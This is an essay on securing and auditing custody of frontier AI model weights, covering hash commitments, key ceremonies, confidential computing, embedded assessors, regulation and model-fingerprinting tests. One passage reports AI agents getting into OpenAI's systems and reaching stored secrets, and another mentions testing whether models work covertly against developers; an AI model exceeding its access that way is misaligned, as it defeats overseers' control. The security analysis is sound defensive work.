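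Copies of the weights collect outside the training system, in backups, on machines used to test the model, and in a cloud company's automatic snapshots. An engineer investigating a fault during the run may have kept a checkpoint and forgotten it. The auditor can ask the cloud company directly for a list of storage volumes, compare it with the inventory, and examine some volumes chosen at random. If the inventory lists no unexpected copies, she should suspect that it is incomplete.

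The list also has to be accurate as of a single moment. If staff can copy files while the auditor is counting, she may finish with a list that was never accurate. The developer should block new copies during the count and delete every copy that nobody will give a signed reason to keep.

### Three strengths of record

A developer could stop after the commitment, or after the inventory. Each further step supports a stronger statement:

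| | Commitment alone | Commitment and inventory | Both, with a wrapping key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can report | The developer computed this hash from these files on this date | The developer also accounted for the copies it found | A quorum also controls the key to every copy kept |
| Extra work | About an hour | Probably days or weeks | An HSM ceremony and changes to the servers |
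| Main weakness | Covers no other copies | A listed copy can leak the next day | Servers have to decrypt the weights to use them |

The commitment alone takes so little effort that every developer could reasonably make one. A witness matters even here, because anyone can publish 32 bytes they received from somebody else. The published hash therefore doesn't prove that the developer had the file, but an auditor can watch the developer calculate it.

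The inventory makes the record useful for custody, but it can be out of date the next day if someone with access to a listed copy makes another without recording it.

The developer encrypts every copy of the weights that it keeps with a wrapping key, and an encrypted copy is useless without that key. The weights existed in readable form for months before the ceremony, but the wrapping key doesn't exist until an HSM generates it in front of the auditor. The argument by induction for a root key therefore also works for the wrapping key, and the developer can guard the wrapping key the way CAs already guard their root keys.

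A wrapping key does nothing about readable copies that somebody took before the ceremony.

### Making and using the wrapping key

HSMs handle small amounts of data, so the HSM would probably not encrypt 2 TB itself. A server would encrypt the files with a fresh 32-byte data key, and the HSM would then encrypt the data key with the wrapping key. The data key would be readable in the server's memory for a short time, so the auditor would have to watch the server as closely as the HSM. This means checking its start-up disc, disconnecting it from other networks and seeing it wiped afterward.

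Encryption makes the secrecy of the weights depend on a 32-byte data key. A leak far too slow to carry the weights, such as the one through faked hardware failures, could carry the key in about five hours. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, so the developer should still limit outgoing data as strictly as if the files were unencrypted.

Before anyone deletes the readable originals, the developer should decrypt each copy on an isolated machine and compare its root hash with the commitment. The auditor can also record a hash of each encrypted file so that she can check the files in later years without anyone decrypting them.

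A developer that loses its wrapping key loses the model, which might cost $100 million to train again, whereas a CA can replace a lost root key. Some managers will therefore want to keep an unencrypted spare, but even one would defeat the protection. A quorum that survives several losses, such as three of seven, and a tested backup at a second site reduce the temptation to keep one.

The comparison with CAs fails when the key is in use. No HSM can run a trillion-parameter model, so the servers have to decrypt the weights. Custodians also can't approve every key release in person. If each of the 12,500 working copies in the earlier example restarted once a month, the custodians would have to approve about 417 releases a day.

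### Releasing the key only to approved machines

Confidential computing can automate those releases. The custodians approve a list of hardware and software, and a server gets the data key only if attestation shows that it is on the list. Attestation here means a statement signed by the hardware, not by an accountant. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that anyone can trace to the manufacturer. The key service releases the data key if the hash matches one on the approved list.

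Companies already sell or describe most of this. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a model that its owner encrypts and signs before publishing, and that can be used only on a machine that passes attestation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs models on Nvidia accelerators in confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents the approach as protecting both weights and users' data. The same isolation can keep the operator from reading customers' prompts, so developers have a commercial reason to build it. The connection to a witnessed wrapping key and an auditor's report is an inference.

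The slowdown from confidential computing has become fairly small for running models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared performance with confidential mode on and off on one machine with eight B200 accelerators. A well-configured system lost 1% to 3% of its throughput. Standard software with poor settings lost 30% to 40%, mainly because every instruction to an accelerator crosses an encrypted channel. Grouping the instructions in advance removes most of that loss. Training on all eight accelerators lost 10% to 13% of throughput because the accelerators constantly exchange encrypted data.

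Those measurements don't show whether the method would work for a frontier model. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory (183 GB each), so a 2 TB model would need a second machine, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They also assumed the method was secure and tested only its speed.

The security has known gaps. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), confidential mode controls who can read an accelerator's memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. Someone who attached a probe to the hardware might therefore read the weights. Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, describe the weights as encrypted in that memory. But the overhead they list comes from the links between components, not from the memory, so *CloakLM*'s account seems more likely to be right. *From Models to Services* (2026) adds that attackers can learn secrets from these systems indirectly,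 for instance through side channels such as timing.

Every machine that handles the weights also has to take part because, as Jain and colleagues point out, one unprotected component breaks the chain. When elsiejang1 described the market in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing, and Anthropic was using them alongside Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. A developer in that position would have to keep some models off the unsupported chips or report part of its fleet as an exception.

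Attestation also shows only which software is running. If the approved software has a debugging command that writes the weights to a disk, an approved machine will run it. Anyone who can change the list of approved software can get the weights, so the list matters as much as the key. A quorum of custodians should have to approve each change, and an auditor should review each program on the list.

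A hostile state with access to the building could probably defeat these measures. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. For custody, this suggests supplementing encryption with sealed server racks and cameras.

### When a changed model needs a new entry

After training a model, developers usually fine-tune it for particular tasks, and they often compress it by rounding its numbers to fewer bits (quantisation). The compressed version may work nearly as well, but its hash is completely different. If the custody record covered only the original, the developer could truthfully report perfect custody of it even if copies of the compressed version had spread widely.

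A reasonable rule is that the developer adds an entry whenever it stores a file that someone could run, alone or together with a recorded file, and whose hash isn't yet in the record. Under this rule:

- A fine-tuned or compressed model needs a new entry that names the model it came from.
- An adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies a larger model, needs an entry that names the larger model, because it is useless without it.
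- The same weights in another file format need an entry, since the hash changes.
- Another copy of a recorded file needs only a new line in the inventory.
- A temporary copy in the memory of an approved machine needs neither.

Spoczynski and Melara also hold that each such change requires new hashes and a new signature. Gan and Ghodsi's system can produce a separate hash for each layer, so if fine-tuning changes only some layers, the hashes show which ones are unchanged.

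The custody record for a compressed model needs more than the original's hash and the name of the compression method. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of compressed open models and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to reproduce the files exactly. The same weights and settings can produce different bytes on different computers, because small rounding differences affect how the compression program scales each block of numbers.

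Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the most common four-bit format. When they also supplied a compiler setting and, where necessary, the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched on one type of processor and five on another.

They recommend that whoever compresses a model sign a statement of the inputs: the original's hash, the recipe, any calibration data, the computing environment, and accompanying files such as templates. A developer that compresses its own weights can record all of this as it works. An auditor can then repeat the compression and check that the file came from the recorded model. The hash of the finished file is still the essential item in the custody record, because it identifies the file the developer has to guard.

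A full ceremony for every new version would be excessive. The developer could add routine entries itself, encrypt the new files under the existing wrapping key, and have the auditor review the additions once a year. Each entry should include the hash of the previous one, as in a training transcript.

### What an auditor could sign

The published report can be more informative than a certificate authority's. It can give the commitment, the time, the number of copies kept and checkpoints deleted, the size of the quorum, and any deviations from the script. Locations, serial numbers and custodians' names are more useful to a thief, so they can stay in a confidential annex whose hash is in the report.

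The opinion itself has to be narrow. Whoever signs it could responsibly write something like this:

> In our opinion, management fairly states, in all material respects, that at 18:00 UTC on 5 March 2027 Schedule B listed every copy of the files in Schedule A that management had found through the search described in Schedule C, and that management had encrypted each copy it kept under a wrapping key that an HSM generated in our presence.

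A second sentence should give the exclusions:

> We express no opinion on whether other copies existed, on the security of machines that decrypt the weights, or on what happened to the weights or the wrapping key after that time.

The phrase "had found through the search" ties the statement to a described search, which gives the auditor something definite to test and lets readers judge how hard the developer looked. If the statement covered "every copy that exists", the auditor would be vouching for something she could not establish. She could safely sign a statement covering "every copy known to management", but a developer could satisfy that wording by not looking.

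The sentence also contains no claim that the files came from a particular training run. The auditor could add one if she had checked a training transcript, but she would need to name the method she used. She would also need agreed criteria for what counts as an adequate search, inventory and key ceremony. WebTrust's key ceremony criteria could largely apply to the wrapping key, but someone would have to write new criteria for the search and the inventory.

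## Who would witness, and who could require it

No AI developer has to let an auditor draw up a custody record. CAs hold witnessed ceremonies because a root store operator can refuse their new roots or stop trusting their old ones, and nobody has quite that power over AI developers.

### What makes a CA comply

A browser maker can punish a CA by changing its own root store, without a court or a new law. Websites want certificates that work for every visitor, so a CA that loses the trust of one major browser can lose most of its customers even if the other browsers still accept it.

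A CA can lose a browser's trust through poor procedure alone. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established CA, after a series of compliance failures, although nobody had stolen Entrust's keys. Seven months later Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo. Chrome kept accepting Entrust's older certificates until they expired, so websites had time to switch. A phased penalty like this is easier to use than one that breaks thousands of websites overnight.

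Browser makers also have a motive, since their users suffer when a CA misbehaves. Checking takes them little work, because the CA hires the auditor and the browser maker only has to read the report.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that a regime needs four elements: an institution with the authority and expertise to lead it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Regimes that were weak in one of these had more frequent security gaps.

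The certificate system has all four: the root store programmes, the Baseline Requirements, the audits and the threat of removal. For model weights, some requirements exist and outside assessors have started work at two developers, but no developer's business depends on an assessor's findings about custody.

### What the law asks about weights

The most specific text comes from the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect each model and its physical infrastructure adequately against attack. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details, and a developer can sign it to show that it complies.

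The code does ask each signatory to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that holds weights it has not published. The signatory should also encrypt stored weights, decrypt them only into temporary memory, set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage, and use confidential computing where appropriate.

This register is already close to the inventory in a custody record, but it is internal, it lists places rather than hashes, and no auditor has to watch the developer compile it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined.

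Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. That last power is the nearest existing equivalent to removing a root, though it would hurt the developer and not someone who had stolen the weights.

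California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish a framework covering, among other things, how it secures unpublished weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore holds each company largely to standards the company wrote itself, much as section 6.1.1.1 holds a CA to its own practice statement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, note that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting requirements.

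Under SB 53, theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft before it hurt anyone would not have to report it under that heading. The European code is stricter, and its signatories are expected to report a theft of weights within five days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days. None of these texts requires a witnessed ceremony or a published hash of the weights.

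The main change in 2026 was voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A signatory can keep that pledge without letting anyone check where its weights are.

### Buyers, insurers and cloud companies

A government can set conditions as a customer that it has not set by law. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme in which American agencies buy AI only from developers that a third party has audited for security. The scheme would extend FedRAMP, the programme through which the government already approves cloud services. An agency could fairly easily add a custody record to the conditions of purchase.

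The scheme would reach only developers that want federal business, however, and if the conditions were too strict, some of them would stay away. Mitch and colleagues compared it with three other approaches:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
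| Certification that the industry runs | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The certificate system looks most like the third row, but it gets much better compliance than the table suggests, because a CA can't realistically opt out. An industry certificate for AI developers would be voluntary, and a developer without one could keep selling.

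Private customers can ask for anything in a contract, but few have much reason to ask about custody of the weights. If somebody steals the weights of a model that a bank uses, the bank's service works as before. Most of the harm falls on the people the thief uses the model to attack, who usually have no contract with the developer.

Insurers might price the risk that a stolen model injures somebody and offer a discount to developers with good custody records, but they have no need to inspect a risk they can exclude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that insurers have been asking governments to settle whether policies may exclude AI risks. It proposes that governments settle this quickly and require any frontier developer that sells to them to have explicit cover for those risks, which might give insurers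 a reason to demand evidence.

Cloud companies come closest to browser makers in practical power, since most developers can't train a large model without renting a lot of hardware. They could also confirm parts of an inventory from their own records. But they would make poor enforcers because their interests are tied to the developers'. Amazon and Google both rent computers to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Google also trains its own models. A developer with its own data centres could ignore them.

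A state sometimes gets leverage when a company needs its permission for something else. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI before letting it restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. A witnessed custody record could have been another concession. But opportunities like this are rare and affect one company at a time.

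### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require narrow redactions.

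This was an improvement on the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or cut any part of it. METR wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under those earlier terms, and Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor cut anything from it.

The redactions have been less narrow in practice. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state which findings relied on the redacted evidence.

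These terms would probably require fewer redactions in a custody record than in a report on research methods, because knowing the number of copies or the size of a quorum doesn't help a competitor train a model. The auditor would still need the right to disclose that something was redacted. Otherwise, a report could list eleven copies without readers knowing that the auditor was barred from discussing a twelfth.

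METR's independence is disputed. It is funded by donations, has never taken funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so it is more financially independent than an accounting firm, which is paid by the companies it audits. However, METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

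The second objection seems to me the weightier of the two for custody, because social ties can be managed by choosing different people.

A CA can dismiss its auditor too, but it must then find another one or lose its place in root stores, whereas Anthropic would lose only some reputation if it ended METR's access.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations will take part:

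- Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, is sending six people for four months.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

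None of these assignments covers who holds the weights, and the terms would hamper a witness who tried to find out. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

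Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that an old checkpoint was still on a test machine, an assessor on these terms could report it after finding the file herself, but not on the engineer's word alone. This restriction is tolerable if she is allowed to look for the file.

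Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious obstacle, which is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A custody record is best made before a model goes into service, while it is still internal, so a witness on these terms could publish nothing about it until release. Transluce takes no payment, however, and its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also states that its access is not "employee-like".

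Goodfire would be the weakest witness of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

Embedded staff have a clear advantage over a visiting auditor because they can be present before development ends. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint miss problems that arise earlier in development. A witness who arrives late would likewise miss copies of the weights that had already been stolen.

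### Accountants and government institutes

Accounting firms already witness key ceremonies, and they could witness one for the wrapping key without having to learn much. They know much less about training clusters, and an accountant who has never seen one may not think to ask about a cloud company's automatic snapshots.

Government institutes can bring knowledge of foreign intelligence services that no private firm has. Developers already work with some of them. OpenAI reported, in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), that it had worked with the American and British institutes and had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model. However, a government is a less suitable witness for custody, because it may want the weights for itself and other governments may not believe its report.

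| Witness | Independence | Security expertise | Right to publish | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | The client pays, but professional rules limit other ties | Strong on keys and records, weaker on training clusters | Depends on the contract | Insured, but often limits who may rely on its report |
| METR at Anthropic | Takes no company money, but has social ties | Strong on AI systems, less tested on physical custody | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | Mostly its reputation |
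| OpenAI's four assessors | Varies, from unpaid Transluce to Goodfire | Strong on AI systems, less tested on physical custody | OpenAI can seek redactions, and internal models are off limits for Transluce | Mostly their reputations |
| Government institute | Free of the company's money, but not of politics | Potentially the strongest | The government decides | Hard to sue |

No candidate does well in every column, so a team makes more sense than a single witness. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do. For a custody record, an accounting firm could lead and sign, a security company could search the storage, and an embedded assessor could report on what happened during the run.

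Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. AI assessors would then have something to lose besides their reputations, as WebTrust auditors do.

### Where one witnessed day would fit

Outsiders need a way to tell a thorough audit from a brief one, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

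| Level | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Collusion among several parties, and hardware altered before delivery |
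| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

A one-day ceremony is too short and too narrow even for AAL-1. The levels describe confidence in a company and its systems, while the ceremony covers one key and one set of files. Within that scope, however, the ceremony provides better evidence than AAL-1 usually does. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, whereas a witness sees for herself that the HSM reports a new key and that two computers get the same hash.

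The levels become useful when the auditor checks the inventory. An auditor who accepts the developer's list after a few questions is working at about AAL-1. If she interviews staff in several departments, picks storage volumes herself and tests what is on them, she is closer to AAL-2. At that level she would still assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving her, so she could miss a hidden server with a copy of the weights.

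To support the claim that no other copy exists, she would need something like AAL-4, which includes unannounced inspections, rewards for employees who disclose a theft, and laboratory tests that destroy samples of the hardware. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 was not yet feasible and would be possible in late 2027 at the earliest, if large investments began soon.

They also warn auditors against examining the most visible system and missing the rest. A developer may have test versions, models customised for particular clients, and weights in a data centre that a client controls. Even a perfect ceremony for the flagship model would cover none of these. According to the proposal, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

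Its remedy for outdated findings is that each finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. This would suit a custody record well. The record could lapse, for example, if the developer stored an unlisted copy or changed the list of approved software without a quorum.

### The case against making it compulsory

For the largest developers, cost is the easiest objection to answer. An AAL-1 audit at $600,000 plus a day of idle accelerators at $800,000 comes to $1.4 million, or 1.4% of a $100 million training run. For a company that spends $5 million on a run, the audit alone would cost 12% of the budget. Mitch and colleagues found that good regimes match their requirements to each company's risk and capacity, which here would mean exempting small runs. It would also make sense to exempt developers that plan to publish their weights, since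 they don't need to prove custody of them.

Delay is a stronger objection. The inventory could take weeks, and for part of that time nobody could make new copies, just when several teams want the model for testing. A developer that kept a good register during the run, as the European code calls for, would need much less time, but a company racing a competitor will resent any delay. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would at least delay them all.

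A witness also learns things the developer wants to keep secret, such as where the weights are and how large the cluster is, and she may work for a competitor the following month. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on site, on monitored company devices, and that firms use "clean teams", whose members stay out of any decision the information could influence. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, because a hash and a test decryption are enough. Thieves could still want the full list of locations, but signatories of the European code should already have such a list.

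False comfort is the objection I would expect to last.

A newspaper may report that auditors "certified" a model as secure when they only counted the copies that management had found. A paragraph in the auditors' report listing what they did not check would help only the people who read it. Gyges makes a similar complaint about METR, that its presence could be used to evade real oversight.

In the certificate system, Mozilla's reviewers read ceremony reports before they accept a root, though even they accepted SwissSign's despite its twenty-day gap. Nobody currently has the job of reading custody records for model weights. If a legislature required the records without appointing someone to read them, developers and auditors would probably settle on a template that satisfied the law but contained very little.

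A general mandate would therefore be premature, particularly as nobody has tried the procedure yet. The European Commission could run a trial without a new law by asking one signatory of the code to compile its register for a new model in front of an outside auditor, and then assigning somebody to read the result. If the trial worked, government buyers could make a witnessed record a condition of sale. Legislators would also have a tested procedure to copy if they later decided the risk of theft justified a mandate.

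## Testing later claims about who holds the weights

A custody record matters most when someone, such as a regulator, insurer or journalist, has to judge a claim made months after the auditor left. They will usually have the published report and a statement from the developer, but no access to the weights. Five claims are likely to come up, and the record supports some of them much better than others.

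### "These are the weights we finished on that date"

The auditor tests this claim mainly by checking the commitment. The auditor hashes the files again, with the salt if there is one, and compares the result with the published value. If the two match, the developer had exactly these files on the day of the ceremony.

A match doesn't show that the developer finished training on the day it committed to the weights, because it could have completed the file months earlier. To rule this out, the developer has to include something in the training run that nobody could have known before that day, such as a public random number published that morning. It could use the number to choose the order of the last day's training data. A training transcript would then show that the final weights came later than the number.

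If the hashes differ, the auditor should first check whether the weights are the same but in another format. If converting them back doesn't reproduce the recorded hash, the claim is false. An older backup with the same hash would also refute the claim, because it would show that the developer finished the weights earlier than it stated.

### "We still hold them in the listed places"

The inventory records where the disks were kept on the day of the ceremony. An auditor can visit those sites, compare serial numbers and seals, and hash the encrypted files. She should have colleagues check all the sites at the same time, because otherwise the developer could move one disk between visits and pass it off as two.

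The word "still" also extends the claim to the months since the ceremony, and for that period the claim depends on an unbroken chain of custody. A device missing without a recorded explanation, or a logged export to an unlisted location, would refute the claim.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method for tracking AI chips, by locating them at one point in time and then keeping them under watch. This is easier with chips than with weights, because theft removes a chip from its rack but usually leaves the original weights on the disk.

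### "No single employee can take them"

The record shows the size of the quorum on the day of the ceremony. A later claim about the quorum also needs a custody chain, because the number of people needed to use the wrapping key can fall without anyone changing the rule. If the quorum is three out of seven and two custodians leave and give their cards to a third, that person can use the key alone. The auditor therefore has to check who has each card now.

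The quorum doesn't cover the servers that decrypt the weights, so the auditor also needs a list of everyone who can read those servers' memory or change their software. She could ask a tester with one engineer's permissions to try to take a file. If the tester succeeds, the claim is false, but if the tester fails, another engineer's permissions might still be enough.

The word "employee" also leaves out contractors, the cloud company's administrators and software. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), AI agents got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. If three custodians approve requests with passwords, one agent that finds all three passwords can act as the whole quorum. Physical cards in separate safes protect better against this.

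### "Nobody else has a copy"

No record of known copies can prove this, because an undiscovered copy, perhaps taken during training, would leave every entry unchanged.

A single outside copy disproves the claim that no outsider has the weights, and its holder can show they have it without handing over the whole file. The auditor asks for 20 of the 500,000 chunks, chosen at random, and checks their hashes against her private list. Someone with only half the file would have all 20 about one time in a million.

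Failing to find a copy makes the claim more credible, but how much more depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has taken a copy. If an investigator runs a search that would uncover half of all such thefts and finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. If the search would uncover 90% of thefts, the chance falls to about 1%, but if it would uncover only 10%, the chance is still about 9%.

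The best evidence comes from controls that were in place before the weights had any value, such as limits on outgoing data that applied from the start of training. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for many kinds of claim. These seem particularly useful here, since an engineer may know about a copy that isn't in any log. If a developer won't let its staff speak freely to the auditor, an outsider should trust the claim less.

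### "This leaked file is, or is not, our model"

A hash can identify only an exact copy. If the leaked file has the recorded hash, it is a copy of the recorded weights, but if it has a different hash, it could be an unrelated model or the developer's own model with one number changed. The private chunk hashes are little help once fine-tuning or compression has changed nearly every chunk.

Researchers have therefore looked for traces that survive such changes. One comes from the random numbers that a model's weights are set to before training. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary. Two models that start from different random numbers should have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order.

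*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether two models are unrelated. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely. With ten units, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 3.6 million, and with thousands it is negligible. The test therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would match at least this well.

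The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues' second version compares two sets of values that a thief would apparently have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance. It still identified a model after they replaced one layer with another twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the model's 32 layers.

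### How often the tests are wrong

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs (slightly fewer for PCS, which can't read one compressed format). All six need access to the suspect file:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
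| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling doesn't change | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same prompts | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal activity related to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How strongly each layer changes the internal activity | 100% | 0% |

TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method. The three methods with high false-alarm rates fail partly because models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity. A statistical bias also inflates the similarity scores. Under conditions typical of these tests, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the bias reduced that score to 0.001, but unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80.

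A high similarity score means little without the scores of unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports similarity of at least 0.9879 between a model and its pruned copies, which have had parts removed to save space. But when Tang and colleagues tested AttnDiff's method, unrelated pairs averaged 0.751. They counted anything above 0.5 as related, and a stricter threshold would probably work better for AttnDiff.

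The error rates also depend on the models in the test. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) used 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models and allowed at most 1% false alarms. PCS found only 43% of the related pairs, and REEF found 30%. Ritch's own method found 96.7%, and AWM found all of them, although AWM's creators had chosen the pairs.

Ritch's method measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for identical models to about 1.571 for models with nothing in common. The typical distances show which alterations it can see through:

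| Relationship between the two models | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| One is an 8-bit compression of the other | 0.02 |
| One is a fine-tuned version of the other | 0.14 |
| One is a 4-bit compression of the other | 0.26 |
| One is a 3-bit compression of the other | 0.53 |
| One is the other after long further pretraining | 1.44 |
| One is a pruned copy, then trained to imitate a larger model | 1.565 |
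| One learned only from the other's answers | 1.568 |
| Unrelated | 1.568 |

A model trained only on another model's outputs contains none of its weights, so the two should count as unrelated for custody purposes. Missing the pruned copies, however, was a real error. Meta made one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, from Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues' second test did detect that connection. An auditor should therefore run several tests before reporting that a file is unrelated.

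She should also be careful about comparing the recorded model with many others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, comparing it with 1,000 unrelated public models would produce about ten false matches.

Zhu and colleagues' tests and Ritch's do not show which of two related models came first, and both models could also descend from a third. A dated commitment helps because it shows that the developer had its version by a certain day. It also gives some protection against false claims of ownership. *SELF* (2025) examines this risk by testing whether an attacker can make one model's fingerprint resemble another's.

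The leaked file might instead be a smaller model that the same developer trained separately. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that earlier weight tests often confuse such siblings with unrelated models. Their own measure is not accurate enough to support an accusation of theft. Given a pair of siblings and a pair of unrelated models, it ranked the siblings as closer 85% of the time, and only 77% when Ritch repeated the test.

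### When only the answers are available

A thief may offer the stolen model as an online service without releasing the file. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a test for this situation and evaluates it on five base models and about 700 suspect models. The test uses specially constructed prompts, and its thresholds are set using models known to be unrelated.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one model was derived from another, based on the order of the training data. A model tends to assign slightly higher probability to text from late in its training than to text from early on. The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the training data, and checks whether it rises with the text's position in the original run. If the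 developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model's probabilities could follow that order only by chance. The test was run on more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, the probability of an unrelated model matching the order as closely was at most about one in 100 million.

A good reason to include a commitment to the training order in the custody record is that a developer could otherwise search for an order that happened to fit the suspect model.

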